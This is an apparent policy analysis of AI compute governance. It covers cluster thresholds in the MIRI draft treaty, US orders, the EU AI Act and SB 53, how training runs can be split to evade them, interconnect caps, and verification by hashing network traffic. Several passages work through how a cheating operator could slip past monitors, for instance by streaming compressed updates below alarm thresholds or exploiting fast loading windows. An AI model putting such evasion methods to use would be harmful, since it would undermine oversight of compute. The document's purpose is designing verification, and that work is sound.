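The draft would require governments to move every covered cluster into a declared facility within 120 days. Inspectors should be able to reach each facility within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Governments would keep a register of the chips, including their serial numbers and how they are connected, and update it every 90 days. Moving any of these chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the treaty's technical body. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

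Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it is and accept monitoring, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Smaller sets of chips could stay outside these facilities, as long as nobody combined them into a covered cluster, rotated them between sites to defeat monitoring or used them for banned training.

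Consolidation is meant to let inspectors check a limited number of buildings more thoroughly than they could check thousands of rooms. It is also meant to let the other countries find and disable a country's chips more quickly if that country broke the treaty.

The timetable looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues expect governments to locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but say that moving the smaller clusters could require new buildings. They cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. There could easily be more small AI clusters than that. If 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 were in clusters of 100 H100-equivalents, there would be about 1,570 such clusters to find and move.

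A staged version would start with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, then move to those above 10,000 in the next 30. Inspectors could build up their capacity, but governments would have more time to hide chips.

Governments could leave chips where they are if security features on the chips could verify how they were being used. Scher and colleagues expect these features to take two to five years to develop. Until then, they see consolidation as the only workable alternative to destroying the existing chips. The American order and proposed rule, by contrast, only required owners to report where their clusters were.

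### Rules on the run itself

The EU and California base their rules on the training run rather than the cluster. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, applies to developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Rahman summarises its duties as transparency and incident reporting, with penalties of up to $1 million.

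| Text | Limit on the run (FLOP) | Limit on the cluster | Link speed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, in one data centre | Over 100 Gb/s | Revoked |
| Proposed US reporting rule | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | Over 300 Gb/s | Not adopted |
| MIRI draft | 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of memory | Over 25 Gb/s, as one of three tests | Proposal |
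| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> | None | None | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> | None | None | In force |

A limit on the training run applies however the chips are connected, and it puts the duties on the developer, who knows what the model is for. But a cluster rule, unlike a limit on the run, lets a government find out who has the hardware for such a run, so a regulator can use it to draw up a list of developers to ask.

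Run limits must also specify which computation counts. A rule that counted only the updates to the weights would miss over 80% of the computation in a reinforcement learning run like INTELLECT-2's. The MIRI draft's definition of training includes reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings.

Run limits also go out of date. Ansari notes that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a proposal to raise the EU's limit to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The Act allows updates but has no formula or timetable for them.

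Another American rule, a July 2025 order (Federal Register, 2025), uses power instead of FLOP or link speed. It defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. Outsiders can check power more easily than cables, and the definition clearly includes inference. But it applies to each facility separately, so a run spread over several smaller ones would not qualify.

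A chip export rule of January 2026, also in the Federal Register, focuses on who uses the chips. The company receiving them must check its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users. An independent laboratory must test each shipment. The exporter must also list any remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. A rule like this can cover a customer who rents chips in several buildings, which no definition of a cluster does by itself.

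### Five test cases

A drafter can find many of the faults in a definition by applying it to particular groups of chips.

| Case | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed US rule | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rack of 72 GB200 chips | Too small | Too small | Covered |
| Three servers in one building, each with eight H100s | Too small | Too small | Covered |
| Two halls of one data centre, each with 60% of the US capacity limit, joined at 50 Gb/s | Link too slow | Link too slow | Covered |
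| Volunteers on home internet connections | Link too slow | Link too slow | Covered if large enough |
| 1,000 racks for inference, joined at 50 Gb/s | Link too slow | Link too slow | Covered |

The 72-chip rack's internal links are far faster than any of the speed limits, so only its capacity determines whether a rule covers it. By Rahman's figures, the rack has about 164 times the capacity of an H100, which is ten times the MIRI limit and about 1/600 of the American limit.

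The three servers together have 24 H100s. If the rule tested only connection speed, whether they counted as one cluster would depend on which cable the owner had plugged in that day. The MIRI draft covers them because they share a building, so an inspector doesn't have to check the cables. However, the building test would also group unrelated servers. If ten customers each kept one such server in a commercial data centre, the building would hold 80 H100s, and the draft doesn't say that the chips must have the same owner.

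Together, the two halls exceed the American capacity limit by 20%, but the 50 Gb/s link between them is slow enough that they count as two clusters, and the owner doesn't have to report either. The link's speed doesn't justify this exemption, because Core Automation's run showed that joint training is possible over a 25 Gb/s connection. That connection would also be too slow to meet MIRI's speed test, which requires *more* than 25 Gb/s, but the test for chips that work together would cover it.

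An article summarised in LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this kind of failure the *governance misspecification problem*. A rule uses something easy to measure as a proxy for what its drafters care about, and careless wording or new technology makes the proxy unreliable. Link speed used to be a good proxy for whether computers could train a model together. A speed threshold low enough to make it reliable again would also cover ordinary office networks.

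**The volunteer network.** The median American home downloads at about 1/700 of the speed in the order, so the order's speed test misses volunteers completely. The MIRI draft may cover too much. The 330 machines in Pluralis's 2026 run did about as much work as 22 H100s and were networked to perform one task, so the draft, read literally, would require governments to move all 330 into a declared facility. The draft's speed test is also unclear. If it adds up every connection in the network, about 650 homes uploading at the median speed would exceed 25 Gb/s. Scher and colleagues probably didn't intend that, because they chose the figure to be faster than internet connections outside data centres. It would make more sense to put the duty on whoever organises the run.

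**The inference racks** together have 1.6 times the American capacity limit, but each counts as a separate cluster because the links between them are slow. The speed test usefully leaves out a company that only runs models for customers, provided the links prevent large-scale training. If the same company used ordinary fast links between the racks, it would have to report them, because the order applied to hardware based on what it could do, regardless of how it was used. The MIRI draft covers the racks whatever the link speed, but would allow them to go on running existing models under supervision.

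These cases suggest that the main test should be whether chips are working together, with a shared location or a fast link as evidence that they are. Owners could rebut that evidence, for instance by showing that ten servers in one building belong to ten customers. This definition would be harder to apply than a limit on link speed, because inspectors would have to investigate what the chips are doing together instead of just measuring a cable.

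### Runs split to stay under a threshold

A developer might divide a run among several groups of chips, each below the limit. Under a cluster rule, this can remove the duty to report. Under a run limit, it has no legal effect because the total FLOP is the same, but it may make the run harder for the regulator to notice.

Kryś and colleagues call this *compute structuring* and are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. If the developer rents from several cloud companies, each company sees only a small job, so the companies would have to share information to detect the whole run. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would work within one company but wouldn't reveal what the customer rents elsewhere.

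In Rahman's model, splitting a training run across sites is feasible above the thresholds in the MIRI draft, the EU AI Act and SB 53, but it costs more than training in one place.

A drafter can at least make splitting a cluster an offence. The MIRI draft forbids governments to break up or reassign chips so that they no longer meet the definition. Rahman compares this to splitting bank transactions to avoid reporting rules, a practice that authorities already look for. Enforcing such a ban still depends on finding the split clusters, and Rahman rates four measures that would help, though the ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

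| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

A *chip registry* records who owns each chip, and when it changes owners or goes out of use. It suits this problem because a split run is less efficient and so needs more chips, which are harder to keep out of a registry that covers most of the supply. It is weakest for chips already sold, because location checks would not work on many of them and a developer could combine older unregistered chips with newer ones.

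*Whistleblower programmes* rely on the number of people needed to buy, install and repair the hardware at every site, any of whom could report it. The American financial regulator's programme pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill that would set up a similar programme for violations of chip export rules, and Rahman would extend the idea to unauthorised training. These programmes need no new hardware, but they are much less likely to reach employees of a foreign government.

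The *memory threshold* makes splitting more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Rahman estimates that it would add about 50% to the cost of an illicit 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP run, and that matching the quality of the model would take about five times as many sites. The extra sites make the other measures more effective, since each site adds purchases and staff.

*Inspections* at short notice have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year from 2011 to 2022. Evidence at one site can lead inspectors to the others, though Rahman advises visiting suspected sites at the same time because some training methods can continue after one site drops out. The MIRI draft may have made inspections too easy to block. According to MIRI's summary, a council of the United States and China would have to approve them unanimously, which seems to let either country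 veto an inspection of its own sites.

### How far to trust the estimates

Rahman's results come from a simulator, and the largest runs it covers are far beyond anything developers have published. Its efficiency estimates are based on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of a model. The simulator extends them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman is confident that split runs can cross the thresholds, but considers the exact figures very uncertain above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

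Some of the assumptions favour the developer. The simulator assumes unlimited good training text and allows runs of up to two years, although a longer run gives inspectors and informants more time to expose it. Rahman reports that six months would still be enough to cross the thresholds.

A training run can also cross a threshold without producing a leading model. Rahman estimates that a split run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would produce a model about as good as one from an efficient conventional run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That estimate depends on a formula fitted to much smaller runs, and Rahman says the true figure could be higher or lower. A regulator who cares about capability therefore has somewhat more leeway than the FLOP totals suggest.

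### The burden on ordinary users

Rahman advises against two other measures partly because of how they would affect ordinary users. Capping home and business internet speeds would be an "extreme" burden on people who have nothing to do with AI. Monitoring internet traffic would be a medium burden and would achieve very little.

The memory threshold already looks likely to impose a greater burden than Rahman expects. Rahman's estimate assumes that a standard server has eight chips and 640 GB of memory, half the limit, as H100 servers did. According to figures in Rahman's paper, eight of NVIDIA's next-generation chips have about 1,536 GB of memory and the capacity of 18 H100s. A university laboratory that buys one such server would exceed both limits. Two Rubin chips would be enough to exceed the capacity limit.

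How much this matters depends on what the rule requires. Rahman's proposal would require most owners only to register the server by filling in a form. Under the MIRI draft, the laboratory would have to keep the server in a declared facility and get approval before moving it. The draft's technical body could raise the limit to exempt such owners, but every increase would also allow larger training runs on chips that nobody monitors.

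## Capping the links between chips

A government can limit the links between chips so that they can't work together on a large training run. The United States tried a mild version of this in a 2022 export rule. Researchers have since proposed caps more than a million times stricter, which would let a country show that its data centres are running finished models and not training new ones.

### The export limit of 2022

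The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and officials were to refuse most applications. The rule covered only chips that met thresholds for both link speed and processing performance. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the link threshold as 600 GB/s, totalled over both directions of all a chip's connections except those to its memory. The performance threshold was a score of at least 4,800 on the measure that the MIRI draft also uses, processing speed multiplied by number of bits.

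NVIDIA's A100 scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s, so NVIDIA could take it outside the rule by slowing either its arithmetic or its links. It slowed the links to 400 GB/s to make the A800 for China, and cut the H100's links to the same speed to make the H800. Both new chips kept the full speed of the originals in the arithmetic that AI training uses.

DeepSeek's published work is the best evidence of how much the cap hindered a developer. To train V3 on H800s, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism and used 15% of each chip's processing units to move data. It would have needed some of those units anyway for the network between servers, which NVIDIA had not slowed. The main part of training took 2.66 million chip-hours, which works out to about 340 trillion FLOP per second for each chip, compared with the 400 trillion Meta got from full-speed H100s.

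That comparison is rough because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which should be faster, while its mixture-of-experts model needed more communication than Meta's dense one. We would need the same training run on both chips to know how much of the difference came from the links. Still, the limit clearly made DeepSeek do extra engineering and perhaps slowed its training, but it did not keep the company from training a leading model.

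The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first rule, replaced the link test with tests of computing performance alone, starting in November 2023. A chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, whatever its links, so the rule covered both the A800 and the H800. A second test covered chips with lower scores that packed a lot of performance into a small area. According to Export Compliance Daily, an official said this was meant to stop buyers from combining smaller chips to match a large one. The bureau said it made the change because chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI.

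Link speed has not returned as a main test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to get a licence for NVIDIA's H200 and similar chips. The November 2023 licence requirement remains in force, as the bureau confirmed in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. Compute Law Blog lists the revised policy's limits as a performance score of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s. Exporters must state a chip's link speed when they apply, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, but the rule doesn't cap it. The H200, whose links run at 900 GB/s, would have failed the 2022 link test but can now go to China with a licence.

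One minor threshold for link speed appears to remain in force. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* lists a lower control category from 2022 that includes any chip with links of 150 GB/s or more. This category mainly restricts sales to countries under anti-terrorism controls, such as Iran and North Korea. The bureau reworded the entry in 2023 but seems to have kept the threshold.

### Fast pods with slow links outside

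The 2022 limit slowed every link a little. The newer proposals would leave the links inside a small pod at full speed and slow the links that leave it by a factor of thousands or more. A pod could still run a large model, because the chips that share one copy of the model would all be inside it, but pods could not exchange gradients fast enough to train a model together.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents capping the speed of links between chips as a more precise tool than refusing to sell the chips, since buyers could still use capped chips for most purposes. It also warns that a cap could harm other work that needs many chips, and leaves the question of where to set the cap to further research.

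How well a cap works depends heavily on the speed it allows. Ansari describes a proposal that grew out of a request for comments by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It would limit chips to less than 1 GB/s outside an authorised pod. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, each chip's share of the gradient exchange was about 1 GB/s by the simple formula. If the limit applied to each chip separately, Meta could have complied by making a few changes to its software and still trained at close to full speed.

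Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed in 2024 to build the cap into the chips. In their *fixed set*, each chip would communicate at full speed only with the chips authorised to share its pod. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests encrypting the links, which would let a chip confirm what it is connected to and limit how many chips can join. It leaves open how large a pod should be, how slow the outside links should be, and how an owner would replace a broken chip.

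Scher and Thiergart would instead build the cap into the network equipment. A special switch would connect each pod to the outside at either 1 Mb/s or a normal speed such as 400 Gb/s, and anyone looking at the switch could tell which speed it was set to. Inspectors would visit at random times and watch through cameras between visits. They would also have to check that nobody had tampered with the cables before delivery. Each pod might need a *Faraday cage*, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden device as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for training. Inspectors would never need to see the operator's code, weights or data.

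A third version is software that measures or limits traffic on the operator's own machines. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built the measuring part and tested it on two servers with two A100s each.

| | In the chip | In network equipment | In software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works with existing chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| Development time | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more to spread | Under 2 years | A few weeks |
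| Main weakness | Nobody has built it | The operator can remove it | The operator can falsify it |

The time for the chip version comes from an estimate Ansari cites for governance features on chips in general. Ansari rates the fixed set as speculative and limits on outside equipment as possible in the near term. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own software "trivially spoofable", so it suits a company that wants to build trust better than it suits a government that expects cheating. They report that the company Amodo has built a limiter from network cards that have their own processors, which suggests that the option in the middle column is realistic.

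Caps that rely on networking equipment are easy to change, which helps if the first limit turns out to be wrong or a government later decides that large runs are safe. But a country that abandons an agreement could also restore full speed within days. Caps built into chips would last longer, but that would also make a mistake in the pod size harder to correct.

### A cap for pods of 128 H100s

Scher and Thiergart use Llama 3.1 405B as an example. Meta spread each copy of that model over 128 H100s, so Scher and Thiergart set the pod size at 128 chips. The cap on a pod's links has to be high enough for the text going in and out when the pod runs the model, but too low for gradients.

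1. **Inference.** Llama chooses from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one. Meta reported that 16 GPUs can read about 5,000 tokens of input per second. At that rate, 128 GPUs would read 40,000, which takes 85 KB/s. Writing is slower, at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs, and needs only 17 KB/s.
2. **Ordinary training.** A pod that holds one copy of the model has to send and receive 131 GB/s of gradients, as calculated earlier. That is 1.5 million times the inference figure.
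3. **Training with less communication.** Suppose the pods exchange data every 100 steps and compress it 100-fold, for a saving of 10,000 times. Each pod then sends and receives 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s.
4. **The cap.** It must lie between 85 KB/s and 13.1 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart aim to slow training about 100 times, which gives 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, in each direction.

At 1 Mb/s, an exchange of 8.1 GB takes 18 hours, while the training between exchanges takes about ten minutes. A run that would have taken 100 days would take 29 years. Without the 10,000-fold saving, a single training step would take 75 days.

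The 85 KB/s figure is an estimate from a 16-GPU test, and a larger pod may serve more tokens per chip. As a check, Scher and Thiergart calculate how fast a pod took in text while Meta was training the model. They get 45 KB/s, about half the first figure, so the estimate is probably the right order of magnitude.

With a slowdown of 100 times, 128 pods training together under this cap would make little more progress than one pod alone, so a cheating operator might as well use one pod. Running for a year at the speed Meta achieved, one pod of 128 H100s would do 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That is half of what DeepSeek-V3 took, and above the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Limiting what a pod can do alone would require limiting its size.

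### Pipelines under the cap

An operator could also put a different part of one model in each pod. For Llama 3.1 405B, sending a token's activations forward and their gradients back takes about 31,000 times as much data as sending the token itself. That ratio is large, but far smaller than the 1.5 million above.

Scher and Thiergart imagine an operator who claims that 128 pods are running finished models, when each pod actually holds one stage of a model 128 times as deep as Llama. They assume the model is only 5,000 numbers wide, which keeps its traffic low. At 16 bits per number, the activations for one token take 10 KB, so a link of 125 KB/s carries 12.5 tokens per second. If compression and other methods cut the data 100-fold, the link carries 1,250 tokens per second, about 1/2,000 of the 2.6 million per second that Meta's run processed.

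This overstates the slowdown, because Meta was training a much smaller model. If each stage held as many weights as all of Llama, the same chips could process only about 21,000 tokens per second without a cap, so the cap would make them about 17 times slower. The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. At the capped rate of 1,250 tokens per second, the chips would process 39 billion tokens in a year, far too few to train a model with 52 trillion weights well. One pod working alone on an ordinary Llama would process 17 times as many.

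### Loading a model through a slow link

The cap would slow honest operators whenever they load a model. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 GB, which would take 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let each pod switch to full speed periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, the weights load in 16 seconds, so a one-minute window would be enough. Waiting for the next window would inconvenience a company that moves chips between models as demand changes.

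A cheating operator could also exploit the windows if data could flow both ways. Pods could then exchange their full changes every 48 hours, which averages 4.7 MB/s, or 38 times the cap. But they would take about 28,000 steps between exchanges, and Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo with at most 2,000. The pods' copies of the model would drift much further apart than in those tests, and the published experiments give no reason to expect a good result.

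A verifier can narrow this opening further by letting data flow only into the pod during a window, since loading a model sends no data out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the weights could first go to a server the verifier trusts, which would confirm that the pod is allowed to run them. This makes the cap more secure but less appealing, because the verifier has to handle the operator's most valuable files or find a way to check them without seeing them.

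### Images and video

An image takes up far more data than a page of text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic on their two servers during several kinds of work:

| Work | Traffic between servers |
|---|---|
| Answering text requests | About 10 KB/s |
| Making one image every two seconds | Peaks of 700 KB/s |
| Making short videos | Bursts below 1 MB/s, with long gaps |
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s |

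Video caused less traffic than images because each clip takes much more computation. All the inference stayed below the paper's proposed limit of 1 MB/s, and the paper concludes that images and video are less of a problem than critics feared.

Their result depends on the units of the limit and the size of the cluster. Their limit of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) is eight times Scher and Thiergart's 1 megabit per second, and the image traffic would have been more than five times the lower limit. They used only four GPUs. If 128 GPUs made images at the same rate per chip, the peaks would reach about 22 MB/s. That is more than the 13.1 MB/s that low-communication training needs, so no single cap could allow the image generation and prevent the training.

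Compressing the images would help. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping most pods for text and watching the rest more closely, or letting models take in images but produce only text. Any of these would work for a company that mainly sells text, but if a company sells images or video, the pods that need closer watching might make up most of its data centre.

### Reinforcement learning

The cap depends on training looking different from inference, but most of the computation in reinforcement learning is inference. Pods can generate answers continuously and send them out as text, as INTELLECT-2's contributors did over the internet, while staying well within the limit. An operator could then update the model in a place with no cap, or inside a single pod.

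The cap does slow the delivery of new weights, which the pods need from time to time. Even if only 1% of the weights in a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B changed, sending them at 1 Mb/s would take 18 hours. INTELLECT-2's contributors never worked with weights more than two steps out of date. An operator under the cap would have to collect much larger sets of answers between updates, or wait for the next fast window. A verifier who checked the weights at each window would also notice that they kept changing, which is unusual for a finished model.

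Scher and Thiergart accept that a shift of this kind could make the cap ineffective, and that its details would have to change as training does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave the problem to later work. They also mention *LoRA*, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so its gradients are small too. Caps therefore limit the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but only weakly limit what developers do to it afterwards. As this later training takes a growing share of the compute, a cap covers less of what makes a model capable.

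### How much margin is left in 2026

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the long-term value of fixed sets "increasingly questionable" because methods for training over slow links keep improving. So far, those methods have not reached the 10,000-fold reduction in uploads that Scher and Thiergart assumed in 2024. Covenant-72B, the largest published run over the internet, reduced uploads about 2,200-fold by exchanging data every 30 steps and compressing each update 73-fold compared with 16-bit gradients. At 1 Mb/s, a Covenant participant would have needed 4.4 hours to upload the result of 20 minutes' training, and another three and a half days to download everyone else's results.

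A cap may not stop the training of small models. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a model with 8 billion weights using DiLoCo, with 500 steps between exchanges. This cut the traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but their monitor still caught it because each exchange caused a burst of 150 to 200 MB/s. Someone trying to evade the monitor could have compressed each weight's change to 4 bits and sent the changes in a steady stream. With 1,000 steps between exchanges and 10 seconds per step, that takes 0.4 MB/s, which is below both their limit of 1 MB/s and their separate alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour.

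The bandwidth chips need to serve text has changed faster. They now serve far more text than they did in 2024, so a cap has to be higher to let them work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that each GPU in a current rack can process up to about 10,000 tokens per second with a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. At two bytes per token, a rack of 72 GPUs needs 1.4 MB/s, nearly 12 times Scher and Thiergart's cap.

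The table compares what training and text inference need from each pod's outside link. It still assumes 10,000-fold savings. For the racks, it uses batches of 63 million tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3's training, and assumes the chips reach 40% of their rated speed.

| Run | Step time | Training | Text inference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B on 128 pods of 128 H100s | 6.2 s | 13.1 MB/s | 0.085 MB/s | 154 |
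| DeepSeek-V3's size on 5 racks of 72 GB200s | 10 s | 13.4 MB/s | 1.4 MB/s | 9 |
| The same on 50 racks | 1 s | 134 MB/s | 1.4 MB/s | 93 |

The ratio is the most that a cap can slow training without also slowing inference. It is higher for 50 racks than for five because more racks finish each step sooner and have to exchange data more often. A cap therefore works better against the largest runs, which need hundreds of racks, than against runs that need only a few. If we used Covenant's savings instead of the assumed 10,000, each ratio would be four or five times higher. With many images, the margin could disappear.

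A verifier can slow training more, while still allowing inference, by setting a lower limit on data leaving a pod than on data entering it. During inference, models process input faster than they generate output, while a pod in a training run has to send about as much data as it receives. By the estimates in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a rack can generate about 100,000 tokens per second, or 0.2 MB/s at two bytes each. Limiting outgoing data to that rate would slow the five-rack training run by a factor of 67 instead of nine.

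Lucid Computing, which is developing such a system, proposes a much looser cap of 1 Gb/s per rack. It relies instead on limiting each rack's memory. A rack would have enough to run the largest current models, which the company estimates have 6 trillion weights, but far too little to train a model ten times larger. A cheating operator would have to split that model over at least 16 racks and pass activations between them. A router would send each request to a random rack, so most activations would arrive at the wrong one.

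Lucid estimates that training would be at least 350 times slower. In one calculation, a rack could process 12,000 tokens per second with no cap. Each token's activations and gradients would make 30 trips between racks, at 8 KB a trip, which comes to 2.9 GB/s. The capped link carries 0.125 GB/s, so the cap alone makes training 24 times slower. Only one delivery in 16 reaches a rack that can use it, which raises the total slowdown to about 380 times. Operators could avoid most of the slowdown from misdirected deliveries if they chose which racks sit behind which router, so Lucid would have auditors assign the racks and reshuffle them.

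These figures come from an analysis that the company generated with an AI model, and the company has not yet built the system or tried to attack it. The design would also be demanding for operators, because a rack could only answer requests. When an agent needed to search the web or run a program, a machine outside the rack would have to do it and send back the result.

More importantly, the design does little to limit the training of models that fit in one rack. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 7 TB for training, and the rack has 13.5 TB. According to the table, training it on five racks requires 13.4 MB/s, a ninth of what Lucid's cap allows. Random routing wouldn't interfere either, because every rack needs the same averaged update. The company says it aims only to stop models larger than today's, but it also expects the cap to prevent efficient training of smaller models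 across several racks, and that expectation looks wrong.

Pods have also grown. A GB200 rack running alone for a year at 40% of its rated speed would do 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nearly six times as much as Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128 H100s. One of NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks would do about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is over the European Union's threshold, without sending any gradients outside the rack. A verifier enforcing a limit at that level would have to divide the racks into pods too small to hold the largest models.

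## Checking a data centre's work from its traffic

A verifier could leave the links between chips at full speed, record what passes over them, and use the record to check the operator's claims about what it ran. Because the traffic contains the operator's secrets, including its weights and its customers' conversations, most designs give the verifier only *hashes* of the data. A hash is a short number, often 256 bits long, calculated from data of any size. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

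### Testing a declaration

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, set out a procedure for a data centre that runs language models for customers:

1. Devices on the cables, called *network taps*, compute a hash of every block of data that enters or leaves. The verifier stores the hashes and the time each one arrived.
2. The operator keeps the data, along with a record of which prompts and answers went into each hash.
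3. The verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to a secure facility that both sides trust.
4. The facility runs the declared model on the same prompts, rebuilds the block of data and hashes it.
5. If the new hash matches the old one, the verifier accepts that the declared work produced that traffic. The facility can then check whether the work was allowed, without showing the verifier the data.

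Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model gives a 120-token answer followed by a 70-token answer. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second, so the facility needs both prompts to reproduce it. If each hash covers more packets, there are fewer hashes to store, but each check requires repeating more computation.

The operator doesn't know in advance which hashes the verifier will pick. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

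1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. This chance doesn't depend on the total traffic, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one. If only 0.01% of the records are false, the same chance requires about 32,000 checks.

Even 0.1% can matter in a large cluster. If the false records hid the same share of the chips' time, an operator with 100,000 H100s could secretly use the equivalent of 100 of them. At the speed Meta achieved, that would amount to 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a year, slightly more than MIRI's draft treaty would allow for a training run.

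Matching hashes also don't show that the chips were busy all the time. For that, the verifier needs *compute accounting*, adding up the chip time that the declared work required and comparing it with the time available. Scher and Thiergart say the aim is to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This is difficult because chips can run at anything from below 1% to about 90% of their rated speed, depending on the work (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). An operator could do a job efficiently, claim that it ran slowly, and use the time saved for something else.

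### Traffic outside and inside the data centre

When a data centre is serving customers, its traffic with the outside world is mostly prompts and answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100-generation GPUs would send out about 40 GB/s, even if each token came with 200 bytes of formatting. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, each copy of the model occupied only 128 chips but needed more than three times that bandwidth for its gradients.

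Taps on the outside links would therefore reveal a training run split between sites, because its gradients would cross those links. They would not reveal a run that stayed inside one building, but they would make it hard for the operator to get the finished model out unnoticed. If the operator instead used the secret model to answer customers, the re-run would give different answers and expose it.

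The traffic among a data centre's own chips reveals much more. It includes gradients, activations and *kernels*, the small programs that the chips run. *LLMPrism* (2025), a system for finding faults in training clusters, can distinguish separate training jobs using about a minute of records of which chips exchanged data. This works because chips in one training job exchange data only with each other. It can't detect exchanges within a single machine.

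This traffic is also much harder to record. Servers exchange data at roughly 100 GB/s, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap would have to keep only random samples or process the data immediately. Links between individual chips are faster still, and tapping them would mean modifying some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. The verifier would then have to check whether the samples match the declared program, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem. If the links are encrypted, the taps are useless unless the operator shares the keys in some protected way.

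### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues treat network taps as one of six ways for rival states to check compliance with an agreement. They have in mind projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a signed record of their work | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Devices compare data sent between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
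| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices measure total chip use, and a trusted facility re-runs samples of the work | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | A violator may need only a few loyal staff |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence in secret | Other countries can't easily check it |

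A complete version of any layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a cheating state would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but the taps and the sensors would both rely on trusted computers to analyse their data. An operator that corrupted those computers could defeat two layers at once.

The three layers that rely on people could be ready soonest. Google's first Gemini paper lists 1,254 contributors, and many of them might notice a violation. Baker and colleagues warn that this advantage will shrink as AI takes over more of the research. Taps and sensors cover only data centres that the verifier knows about, so finding hidden ones takes other measures, such as chip registries and inspections.

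In the same month, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposed "digital perimeters", which would commit the operator to a fixed record of the traffic crossing a cluster's boundary. Cankaya and colleagues have since produced a detailed design for a device that could do this.

### The gateway device

The device would sit just inside the data centre, after the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic. If the traffic stays encrypted, the device hashes it in that form and the operator stores the keys for later checks. It has four main parts:

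- A *warden* rewrites the parts of each packet's address information that the operator could use to hide a message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
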